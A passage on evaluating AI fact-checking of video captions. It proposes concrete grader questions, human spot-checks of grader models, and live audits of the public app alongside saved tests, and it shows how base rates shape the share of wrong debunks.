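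Narrower questions may work better. El Lahib and colleagues asked a model to rate how much later information each web page revealed. It agreed with people on 76.1% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. For captions, the developer could replace "is this evidence sufficient?" with questions that have a definite answer:

1. Does the link open?
2. Does the page contain the same footage?
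3. Does the page's date or place contradict the caption?

People should also grade perhaps 100 answers, without seeing the grader model's grades. If the comparison shows that the grader passes lookalike pictures, the developer can correct the evidence scores or stop using the grader for that question. The grader should preferably come from a different company than the model under test, because two related models may make the same mistake about a picture.

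### What live audits add

A saved test usually runs through an API, with search results that the developer has frozen. A live audit uses the public app on posts that are spreading that day, so it also tests the app's own search tools, hidden instructions and image processing. Because the posts are new, later information can't leak into the evidence. El Lahib and colleagues describe the same trade-off in forecasting, where testing on events that haven't happened yet prevents leaks but means waiting for the answers.

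The tester may wait a long time for a reliable explanation of the footage, and some posts never get one. The tester also can't rerun the audit under the same conditions once the app or the web changes. An audit is therefore a poor way to compare two versions of a prompt, but it is useful for finding failures that the saved test doesn't cover.

Full Fact's trial couldn't produce an error rate. To produce one, the tester should choose the posts before anyone sees the answers, include ordinary posts with correct captions, and keep every reply with its time and links. Two people could then trace the footage independently. The tester could ask the model again after a fact check appears and report those answers separately.

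If the posts are a random sample of what users actually ask about, the audit also shows what share of captions are true in real use. That share strongly affects how far users can trust a debunk. The model in the scorecard called 3.3% of true captions and 75.6% of false ones "refuted". If half of 1,000 solvable posts have true captions, it will debunk about 17 true captions and 378 false ones, so about 4% of its debunks will be wrong. If 90% of the captions are true, the same model will debunk about 30 true captions and 76 false ones, so about 28% of its debunks will be wrong.
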